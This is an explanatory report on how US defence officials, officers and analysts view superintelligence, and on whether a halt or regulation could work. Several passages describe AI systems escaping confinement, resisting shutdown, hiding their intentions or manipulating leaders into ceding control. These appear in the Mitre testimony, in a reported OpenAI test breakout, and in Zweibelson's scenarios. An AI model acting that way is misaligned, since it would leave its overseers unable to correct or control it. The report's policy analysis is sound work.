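# Military views on superintelligence and whether its development could be halted or regulated internationally

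## What is superintelligence, and what would a halt have to stop?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical AI that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and military planning. Some companies say they intend to build it, and military officers, defence officials and analysts have begun to argue about what a state should do in the meantime. A state could try to build it before its rivals, try to hold them back, or agree with them that nobody will build it.

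Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, a lower threshold than superintelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* (2026) gives the usual progression from today's narrow systems through AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Wu Yongming, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, distinguished the two when he said that "AGI is a certainty" and that the ultimate goal is ASI (quoted in Johnson, 2025, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington). Many defence writers do not distinguish between them. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University Press, uses both terms for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities.

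The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters because a claim can be true of AGI but false of superintelligence, such as the claim that people can supervise the machine. If an AGI drafts an operational plan about as well as a good staff officer, its commander can read the plan, find the weak assumption and send it back. Commanders can no longer check plans this way once no officer can follow the system's reasoning, and Zweibelson expects engineers at that stage to fall back on "sheer guessing" about what the system will do next.

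The claim that whoever builds it first becomes unstoppable is at least plausible for ASI, but much weaker for a human-level system. The owner of a human-level system gains something like a large extra workforce, limited by the chips available to run it, and a rival with more factories or a nuclear arsenal could still respond with force. Zweibelson replies that AGI would soon turn into something far stronger. He imagines a system that finishes a doctorate in a month, copies itself a thousand times and uses the new knowledge to improve itself. He may be right, but that is a separate claim about speed, and anyone who moves from "AGI" to "decisive advantage" needs to argue for it.

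In late 2026, AI systems are well short of ASI but more capable than most people expected even a year ago. In February, Zweibelson wrote that the best models scored about 42 to 44 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, and could not independently produce a competitive dissertation. By May, the research group METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours, the most METR can reliably measure. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. In an outside test, Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents given unpublished research questions did all the engineering, but the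 researchers behind the original papers rejected both results. Whether any of this amounts to AGI is disputed.

### Two traps of language

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had suggested the change a week earlier at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'* for the defence news site Defense One, called the new name "an existing term of art".

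The order's full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives SI the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, including route planners and spam filters. SI is therefore the American government's name for AI of every kind, not a synonym for ASI.

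A reader who misses this definition will misread official American statements. The federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* states that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that the country intends to win. In the older sense of the term, that would mean a race to build machines that outthink humanity, but under the order's definition it means that the government wants to lead in AI, as every recent administration has. The rest of the site fits the order's definition better. It offers "SI literacy" to schoolchildren and describes a July 2025 programme to export American chips and models to allies as "The American SI Stack".

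The definition may still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft legislative language for a new one. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing on what it lists as Executive Order 14434, points out that the order does not specify whether the draft will become public, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. For now, the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies. Agencies also need not rewrite old documents, so a Pentagon paper from 2025 will use "AI" where its successor uses "SI" to mean the same thing.

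The other source of confusion is the Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). It literally means "general artificial intelligence", and it can refer to AGI in the full sense or merely to general-purpose AI, such as a flexible tool for factories. China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a clause about exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. In a thread on the internet forum LessWrong titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, members disagreed over whether the clause was about AGI at all. One member saw it as a goal, though it took up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Another replied that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation.

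Specialists also disagree. *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the ambiguity is overblown. CSET's analysts, who say they have studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, trace the phrase to the researcher Pei Wang. He proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order, and kept "AGI" only because he thought people would misconstrue "GAI".

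That history shows where the phrase came from, but not what an official drafting a plan twenty years later meant by it, and translators still differ. Heide uses "general AI" in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. CSET's own translation of Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, uses "general purpose", although the article reports an interview with the scientist Song-Chun Zhu, who wants China to pursue the modelling of human cognition alongside other routes. That sounds much more like AGI than like factory software. Readers have to judge each case from context. In the Chinese text of Wu's remark, the terms appear in Latin letters as "AGI" and "ASI", so the phrase probably does not have the more modest meaning there. Translation alone cannot show whether Beijing is in fact pursuing AGI.

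### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. It starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model fragments of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Further rounds of training then reward the model for finishing tasks or giving useful answers. Zweibelson remarks that engineers grow such a system rather than craft it as they would a car: nobody can trace a model's decision to a particular number the way a mechanic can trace a brake failure to a particular part.

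The unit for all this arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Training compute is the total count of them. A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion fragments needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or close to 10^25 FLOP.

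If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, ten thousand of them would finish the job in about 29 days. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the building needs about 14 megawatts throughout. The job therefore requires advanced chips, a building to house them, a great deal of electricity, data, and the few people who know how to do it.

Companies assemble these ingredients, and armies are mostly their customers. MeriTalk reports that even the US government's new information portal, America.gov, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The state is more involved in China. Johnson describes a system in which the government builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are responsible for turning breakthroughs into products at scale. In either country, a general who wanted to build or stop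 superintelligence would have to work through engineers he does not command. Zweibelson's essay opens with a fictional future in which Washington gets round this by using emergency powers to seize OpenAI in 2027.

Governments can control some of these inputs more easily than others. Chips are the easiest to withhold, because very few firms can make the best ones and a government can ban their export. These bans can be evaded, though. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China. It also describes a push in Congress for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

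Data centres and their power supply are hard to hide, since they need land, permits and a connection to the grid. Local authorities can refuse all of these. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in American communities in November 2026, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. The voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, so the results are weak evidence of their views on superintelligence, but they show that a town can withhold an input to it. Federal policy, by contrast, favours faster permits.

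A government can count the chips in a building from delivery records, but it is much harder to tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In practice, it relies on what the company tells it. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced models and cybersecurity that sets up a voluntary scheme for companies to give a month of access before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense among the bodies that had to design the disclosure framework, and notes that it stops short of licensing or required clearance. Because the access is tied to publication, officials also have little control over a model that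 a company keeps for its own use, and a dangerous system would presumably spend its first months in internal use.

People and ideas are the hardest to control. A state can refuse a visa or pay a researcher to stay, but it cannot make her forget what she knows. A finished model is a file, which can be copied. In Zweibelson's scenario, China reaches AGI partly by stealing and reverse-engineering American work, without repeating all of the spending.

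### Halting, slowing and regulating

A halt stops development beyond a set capability or scale. Regulation lets development continue under rules, such as tests before release or outside audits. Slowing, which falls between the two, lets development continue but makes it take longer or cost more. Export controls are the standard example because they slow the other side but not one's own companies. People who say they want to "stop superintelligence" may mean any of these.

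In November 2026, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI development, federal regulation of the industry, and a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Landes rightly insists on treating these as separate proposals. The pause would last until a system of review exists, a new cabinet-level department would regulate the industry, and the ban would stand until Congress voted to undo it.

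The bills behind the campaign, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced, show that a halt has to limit the computation used in training. According to Landes, they would bar the training of systems above 10^25 operations until a federal safety process is running, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Both are still in committee. The sponsors are worried about capability, but nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so the bills use the number of operations as a proxy, which a company can calculate in advance, as in the sum above. The threshold will become less effective over time because of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Eventually a run below the threshold will produce a model that once took a run above it.

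A halt would have to stop the largest training runs and, over time, deal with the research that makes smaller runs sufficient. It could leave spam filters and models already in use alone. Its drafters would also have to decide whom it binds. An American statute would stop companies within American reach, which is unilateral restraint. Under mutual restraint, a country stops on the condition that its rivals stop too. Most of the military objections are to unilateral restraint, and they do not automatically apply to mutual restraint.

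If Congress wrote the September definition into law, it would also create a drafting problem, because "super intelligence" would mean all AI in one statute and "artificial superintelligence" would mean a forbidden category in another.

### How much a "military view" weighs

Headlines about what "the military" thinks of superintelligence tend to rest on different kinds of text. Official policy, such as a signed order, directive, doctrine or budget line, carries the most weight because it commits the institution and subordinates have to act on it. It can still reveal little about what anyone believes. For example, federal officials will write "super intelligence" from now on, whatever they privately think of the technology. A leader's statements are also not always policy. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House regards people who say "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", but Arnold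 & Porter find no penalty in the order.

An article that a serving officer publishes in his own name does not commit anyone else to its views, but it is decent evidence that an idea is circulating in the military and that superiors will tolerate it in print. Retired officers can speak more freely and may know how decisions get made, but their classified knowledge becomes outdated and some have since joined company boards. Contractors often understand the hardware better than either group, but they also stand to sell more of it if governments decide that they are in a race.

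Think-tank papers are not statements of government policy, and often don't represent the think tank's own position either. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published Heide's analysis, says its research posts represent their authors' views and not the organisation's. Such papers are therefore weaker evidence of a state's intentions than official statements, though an analyst with no rank may well have the better argument.

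In an essay published by a Marine Corps press, Zweibelson urges the military profession to help the "Free World" win the race to AGI while averting the dangers that would remain for the winner. This is one scholar's argument rather than the Marines' position. The order that renamed AI, though odd, is better evidence of what the American government has decided.

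## What have United States defence institutions said about superintelligence?

American defence officials often talk about AI, but mostly about getting existing products to their forces faster. They have said very little about superintelligence. The earliest long treatment of the subject is *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government. The assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering commissioned the report.

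The scientists were partly responding to public alarm. Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat". JASON replied that most computer scientists found such claims "at best uninformed". The fears were about AGI, a research area that then had few people and little money. Progress since about 2010 had come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large datasets, and JASON thought this might affect AGI "only modestly". The scientists also warned against reading too much into the word "autonomy". A drone that lands itself on an aircraft carrier follows a complicated set of rules, and they considered it "not even a small step" towards a machine that sets its own goals.

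JASON was estimating how far away AGI was, and did not argue that it would be harmless. That estimate has held up poorly, because companies built today's frontier models with deep learning, which JASON expected to matter little for AGI. Its warning about reliability has held up better. It said that deep networks fail in ways for which there is "very little human intuition", and Zweibelson wrote something similar nine years later. JASON looked only at unclassified basic research and heard mostly from academics, so its view of the field was narrow. The report is useful as history, but it does not show what the Pentagon thinks now.

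### A committee on general intelligence

The Senate Armed Services Committee's cyber panel discussed AGI at a public hearing in March 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, told senators that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack so complete that the victim could not strike back. He also raised the risk of losing control of an AGI, which might escape its confinement, act against its designers' intentions and, in the extreme case, resist being switched off.

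Mitre spoke as an outside analyst. US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office met the senators privately before the hearing, so the public does not know whether they share his worry.

After the closed meeting, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged the Pentagon to work with private AI developers at once. In July he introduced a bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". House and Senate negotiators then added a similar committee to the annual defence policy bill, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes, but they removed "artificial general intelligence" from its name. The provision became law on 18 December 2025 as U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence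 Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

Congress gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer.

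The committee's first duty is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop ways to defend against its use. In addition, it must examine how advanced AI would affect a commander's oversight of a mission, and whether humans could override the system by technical or other means. The members must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of the report must be public. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

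The section does not use the word "superintelligence", and Lawfare points out that Congress left AGI undefined. The phrase "more advanced than any existing" systems is broad enough to cover both AGI and superintelligence. The clause on human override is the closest any of these defence texts comes to officially acknowledging loss of control, though Congress qualified the guardrails on human decision making with "to the extent practical".

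In a letter of 3 March 2026 to Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, suggested that the committee study how Chinese leaders think about "artificial superintelligence". His office published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, and whether that would give one country a lasting lead. He also asked how China might sabotage American development and how well the United States could detect AI work in secret Chinese data centres, suggesting power use, cooling and the movement of chips as possible signs. Banks was concerned with competition, but anyone checking a rival's compliance with a halt would also need to know how well such work could be detected. The letter did not commit the Pentagon to anything,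 but it requested a briefing for staff within 60 days.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, and none seems to have appeared since. The Pentagon does not have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so it may still have met the deadline. They are more concerned about what happens once the committee exists. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and its busy members may leave the work to subordinates.

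In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's programme for the responsible use of AI. Military Times reports that the programme's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were incomplete in April. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. But the department has since accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and the charter.

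### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its approach to AI in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth directed every component to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects to lead the effort. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models.

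Hegseth called this a race several times, and once an "AI arms race"-style contest of system upgrades, but he was describing a race to put AI to use. He said the United States had a lead "in integrating this technology", and the metrics he ordered track how quickly units deploy AI and how often they use it. He also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. That demand makes sense for a customer, but would be odd for a department racing to own the first superintelligence, since the company that built it could have been using it for months by then. Hegseth did not direct anyone to build a frontier model. He did not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, though the memorandum has a classified annex that may discuss them.

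The sentence critics quote most is Hegseth's statement that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling the department to accept some misbehaviour from its AI systems in order to move faster. But he did not define the word, and it appears in a passage about adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement among the department's offices. Basumallik and colleagues think the sentence suggests that the Pentagon will favour speed when it weighs the security risks of AI, and the rest of the memorandum supports their interpretation. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

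Congress has ordered assessments of the models the Pentagon uses, but on a much slower schedule. Under another section of the same defence act, a standard assessment framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments in January 2028. The requirement covers systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. An early AGI could easily be one of them, and would then not be assessed.

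### What officials said in 2026

Officials who testified to Congress that spring kept to the memorandum's themes. Stanley (2026), the written testimony of chief digital and AI officer Cameron Stanley to a House Armed Services subcommittee on 14 May, is about extending the technology to more than three million users. According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", and gave targeting and battlefield awareness as examples. Both men were arguing for adoption, and their arguments are consistent with supporting a ban on superintelligence.

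Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 19 May that China was "distilling" American models and removing their safeguards, The Cipher Brief reported. Distilling means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Michael said the copies could then serve as cyber, biological or chemical weapons. He put the American lead at six to 12 months and said the country had to stay ahead on "chips, power, innovation and capital formation" to keep and perhaps extend it.

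This claim is about frontier development rather than superintelligence. Michael did not say that the leader would eventually become impossible to catch. Senator Elissa Slotkin, the panel's senior Democrat, asked him why, if winning mattered so much, the government was letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. He called it "a debate" and said the White House had decided that chips two versions behind would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. An administration that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest permanently would find it hard to justify those sales. Michael's answer is only weak evidence of his own beliefs, since he was defending the White House's decision.

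Other estimates of the lead are shorter. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites assessments that put China's open models three to six months behind, and an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. It argues that a gap of that size is militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. It also cites the annual threat assessment that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released on 18 March, in which American intelligence agencies judged China to be the "most capable competitor in this field". They said that China aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, a goal that also concerns AI in general rather than superintelligence.

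The September statements were replies to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who on 12 September called on developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Several of his rivals backed him, but Air Force Secretary Troy Meink disagreed. According to Népszava, a Hungarian daily citing Politico, Meink said that winning the AI race and staying in front is probably among the most important things the United States has to do, militarily and economically, and that the country must not lose. He did not say what winning would consist of. A race to superintelligence might have an end point, unlike a race for better targeting software, but whether a country should want to reach that point first is a separate question.

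On 23 September, hours before the Chinese leader Xi Jinping was due in the United States, Stanley told an event held by Punchbowl News that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk. He conceded that there are "risks with any technology that you're integrating" and said that the American technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead. As evidence of progress, he again cited usage, saying that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, in a department where perhaps 80,000 had used AI before.

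Official uses of "superintelligence" after the executive order of 29 September are easy to misread. Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?* reports that Hegseth told officers and enlisted personnel at Quantico, Virginia, that week that "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" had enabled the spread of low-cost precision strike. He announced the new Autonomous Warfare Command in the same speech. He was evidently using the administration's new word for AI, although his words taken literally would mean that superintelligence already existed and was guiding cheap drones.

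On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Michael among its other leaders. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead in "Super Intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In November the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the "Super Intelligence Office", but said that its mission and existing programmes would not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. None of this shows that the Pentagon has begun pursuing ASI.

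### Loss of control and a mutual halt

In these statements, Hegseth, Michael, Meink and Stanley did not raise the possibility that humans could lose control of an advanced AI system. The danger Michael described was a hostile person with a copied model. He did discuss human control of weapons, and told senators that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of adversaries' current capabilities and lessons from the fighting with Iran. Toh (2025) explains in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that weapons able to select and engage targets without further action by an operator face the directive's strictest review, which senior leaders conduct before development starts. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive.

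These rules are for weapons that people have designed, tested and chosen to launch. Even if the rules worked perfectly, they could be of little help against a system that hides its intentions or resists correction, the problem Mitre raised with the Senate.

Népszava reports that in July AI agents in an OpenAI test broke out of their closed environment and into Hugging Face, an online library of models and data. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that an AI running loose could harm the Pentagon like any other organisation, and that the department is good at assessing risks but had so far neglected to assess this one. Three other Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, complained in a letter of 21 September that agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Trump says the fears are unfounded because advanced AI will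 remain under human control. He may be right about the systems the Pentagon uses now, but whether people could control a superintelligence is disputed.

Stanley's phrase about disarmament is the closest any of these officials came to discussing a halt. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, a lead of six to 12 months would be gone in about a year, and American forces would eventually be fighting with inferior models. That is a serious objection to stopping alone, and it applies to the American pause bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on the day Stanley spoke. But "disarmament" overstates the loss, because a halt on more capable models would leave the Pentagon with everything it already has, including GenAI.mil.

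Sanders had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause and a prohibition on superintelligence. Stanley's objection does not apply to that proposal, because China would also have to stop. His reported remarks do not argue that China would cheat or that its cheating would be impossible to detect. No American defence official appears to have said publicly whether the United States should accept a halt that China also observed and that each side could verify. The steering committee could take up the question in its January report, but Congress did not ask it to.

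## What do officers and former defence officials argue in their own names?

People from the defence world say much more about superintelligence when they speak for themselves. An Army major has written a thesis on it, the head of an innovation group at US Space Command has published a long essay, a former Pentagon official has testified to Congress, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has signed a call for a ban. The views of these few individuals cannot show what officers in general think. They probably lean towards alarm, since an officer who considers superintelligence science fiction has little reason to write about it at length.

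### The next military revolution

In *Singularity Race* (2022), Major Kyle Hopkins argued that an adversary who controlled a superintelligence could end American dominance. He wrote it as his master's thesis at the Army's Command and General Staff College. The thesis carries a disclaimer that the opinions are his own and not necessarily those of the college or any other government agency.

Machines first added to human labour and then replaced much of it, and Hopkins thinks AI is now doing the same to thought. The AI systems of 2022 could beat people at Go or lip reading, but each was useless outside its one task. Hopkins did not expect them to stay so narrow. He cites Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that a machine smarter than people would keep improving itself until it left humans far behind. Whoever developed and controlled such a machine would have an advantage that no rival could match.

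Hopkins draws the rest of his argument from military history, listing five revolutions in Western warfare: the modern nation state, the merging of mass politics with war, industrialisation, the First World War and nuclear weapons. Each gave its first adopters an edge and forced others to copy them. The United States has been the dominant power since 1945, and he warns that dominant powers can suddenly lose that status in such a revolution.

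But Hopkins himself says the early adopters were ahead only for a time. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. A lead in superintelligence would last longer only if the machine improved itself faster than rivals could catch up, so his case depends mostly on Vinge's prediction, with little support from the history.

Hopkins then considers how an adversary might use ASI. He sketches four futures for 2040, including a cold war between countries with equal ASIs and a "singularity race". He says an ASI might, among other things, impersonate people in real time, dominate networks, tailor propaganda to individuals and raise insurgent forces. In his plan, the adversary has to protect the ASI and its "controlling agent", stop or damage other ASIs, weaken the great powers and make its own system even more intelligent. He concludes that ASI is an "extreme risk" to future operations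 in the medium term, and possibly sooner, and recommends that the Pentagon plan for it. He relies on scenarios, including a fictional "Operation Daedalus", which are a sensible way to find weaknesses in a plan but give little idea of how likely these events are.

### A contest unlike an arms race

Zweibelson directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command and has worked in defence for more than three decades. He goes further, and thinks an arms race is the wrong model for the competition to build AGI, by which he means superintelligence. His essay also carries a disclaimer that the views are solely his and not necessarily those of the Marine Corps or the government.

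In the nuclear arms race, both sides ended up with weapons they could control, and each could deter the other. Zweibelson thinks neither condition would hold with AGI. Unlike a bomb, an AGI could change its own purposes without its operators noticing. The first country to build one might also gain such an advantage that no nuclear or conventional force could deter it, and its rivals could not regain parity.

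If a government believes that AGI would be decisive, its last chance to act is just before its rival succeeds. Zweibelson therefore suggests that AGI may be the only emerging threat that, for some societies, "could justify nuclear first strike". This makes the race dangerous before anyone has won it. It is the strongest part of his argument because it requires only that a frightened government with nuclear weapons believes AGI would be decisive, even if AGI is not possible.

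His claims about what happens afterwards are much more speculative. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" for a single authority that runs a whole society and eventually the world. He expects such a system to tolerate no competitor, so an AGI in Berkeley would try to eliminate one about to emerge in Beijing. In one of his fictional scenarios, the American system persuades leaders that only it can stop the Chinese one, and they give it control of the country's defences. The Chinese system attacks within 12 hours, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology.

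Zweibelson calls this kind of conflict "phantasmal war" because it attacks a population's shared sense of what is real, and people may not know it is happening. In another scenario, 80 per cent of Taiwan's citizens lose the will to resist China almost overnight, and most of the rest seldom use computers or certain social media. He calls the study of such conflict "techno-eschatology" and wants officers to take it up. The term adapts an idea from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who described philosophies of war in which history leads to a final battle, after which there is no more war.

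Zweibelson takes much of this from Bostrom and other futurists and offers little evidence that an AI would want to destroy its rivals. An officer could reject the idea of phantasmal war entirely and still worry about the first strike.

### Beall's two races

Mark Beall, who worked in the Pentagon in 2018, agrees that superintelligence is an existential matter but draws a different conclusion about racing. He had left by June 2025, when he told the House select committee on China that the United States was in two AI races and that most people had noticed only one.

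The first is for a commercial, military and geopolitical edge over China. Beall thinks the United States can and should win it. He asked the government to stop Chinese military researchers from buying, stealing or downloading American technology, to remove the bureaucracy that keeps AI from American forces, and to get American systems to allies before they have to choose Chinese ones.

The second race is towards superintelligence, which Beall described as humanity against time and its own creation. He said an existential crisis could result if any country built it under present conditions, particularly a hostile one. In the wrong hands or without safeguards, such a system might destroy power grids, design incurable viruses or empty the world's bank accounts. He told the committee nobody can win this race and countries can only hope to survive it. He therefore asked for a narrow dialogue with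 Beijing about superintelligence while the rest of the competition continued. A treaty might follow if the two sides could find adequate ways to verify it.

Beall (2025) set out the same plan in more detail in a talk a few weeks earlier, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. For the first race, he wanted to end research partnerships between American universities and institutions linked to the Chinese army. He would also stop American cloud companies from renting restricted chips to Chinese researchers, and ban anyone from publishing the weights (parameters) of models above a set capability threshold. He thought the Pentagon should become "twice as lethal at half the cost".

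He also expected violence on the way to AGI. A country that feared permanent inferiority might send commandos, fire hypersonic missiles at data centres or assassinate leading researchers, and he wanted the United States and Britain to be ready to deter such attacks. Zweibelson later made much the same point about first strikes. Beall, though, treated the danger as a reason for diplomacy as well as stronger defences.

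For the second race, he asked for openness between the leading AI companies and the government, classified tests for loss of control, and early warning of foreign AGI programmes. He said "we probably need a grand bargain with the Chinese", which is firmer than anything he told the committee. He also raised nationalisation as a last resort if AGI development threatened the constitutional order. He thought there were perhaps 1,000 days left to act, until early 2028.

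Some of Beall's evidence is thin. To show how seriously Beijing took AI, he recalled seeing a popular book on machine learning on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during a New Year's speech. A bigger problem is that the same companies are in both races, using the same chips and often the same models. Beall wants "deregulation and acceleration" in the first race, which would also speed up the second unless somebody set a boundary between them. He did not say in either speech where that boundary should be. A cap on training compute might work if governments could set it high enough for commerce and low enough for safety, but it would be hard for one cap to do both.

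### A conditional ban

Beall also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released on 22 October 2025. Hardin (2026) gives the full one-sentence text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a somewhat lower bar than greatly exceeding them at nearly all such tasks.

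The most senior military signatory is Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Fortune (2025) listed him among more than 1,000 signatories on the day of the launch. Hardin names no other retired senior officer, but there may be others, since the number of signatories had reached almost 65,000 by the end of that month and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015.

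Mullen's signature is remarkable because he was once America's highest-ranking officer. Hardin quotes several signatories on their reasons, but not Mullen. The sentence he signed doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or whether the United States should stop if China carried on, so his signature is not evidence that he supports unilateral restraint.

Not all supporters of the statement describe it as a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description seems too modest for a text that uses the word "prohibition". The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads the statement as the principle that nobody should be allowed, under anything like present conditions, to do something with a substantial chance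 of bringing about superintelligence. He does not think the statement has to include a particular policy.

Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, also signed. He now directs the Global Risk Program at the Federation of American Scientists, which published *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) and held a forum on AGI with the institute in the US Capitol a month before the launch. Wolfsthal wrote that a technology as lethal as humanity "must not be unleashed" until its developers and funders know that it cannot escape human control. If "unleashed" means released to the public, a company could comply while still building the system in private, which the statement would forbid.

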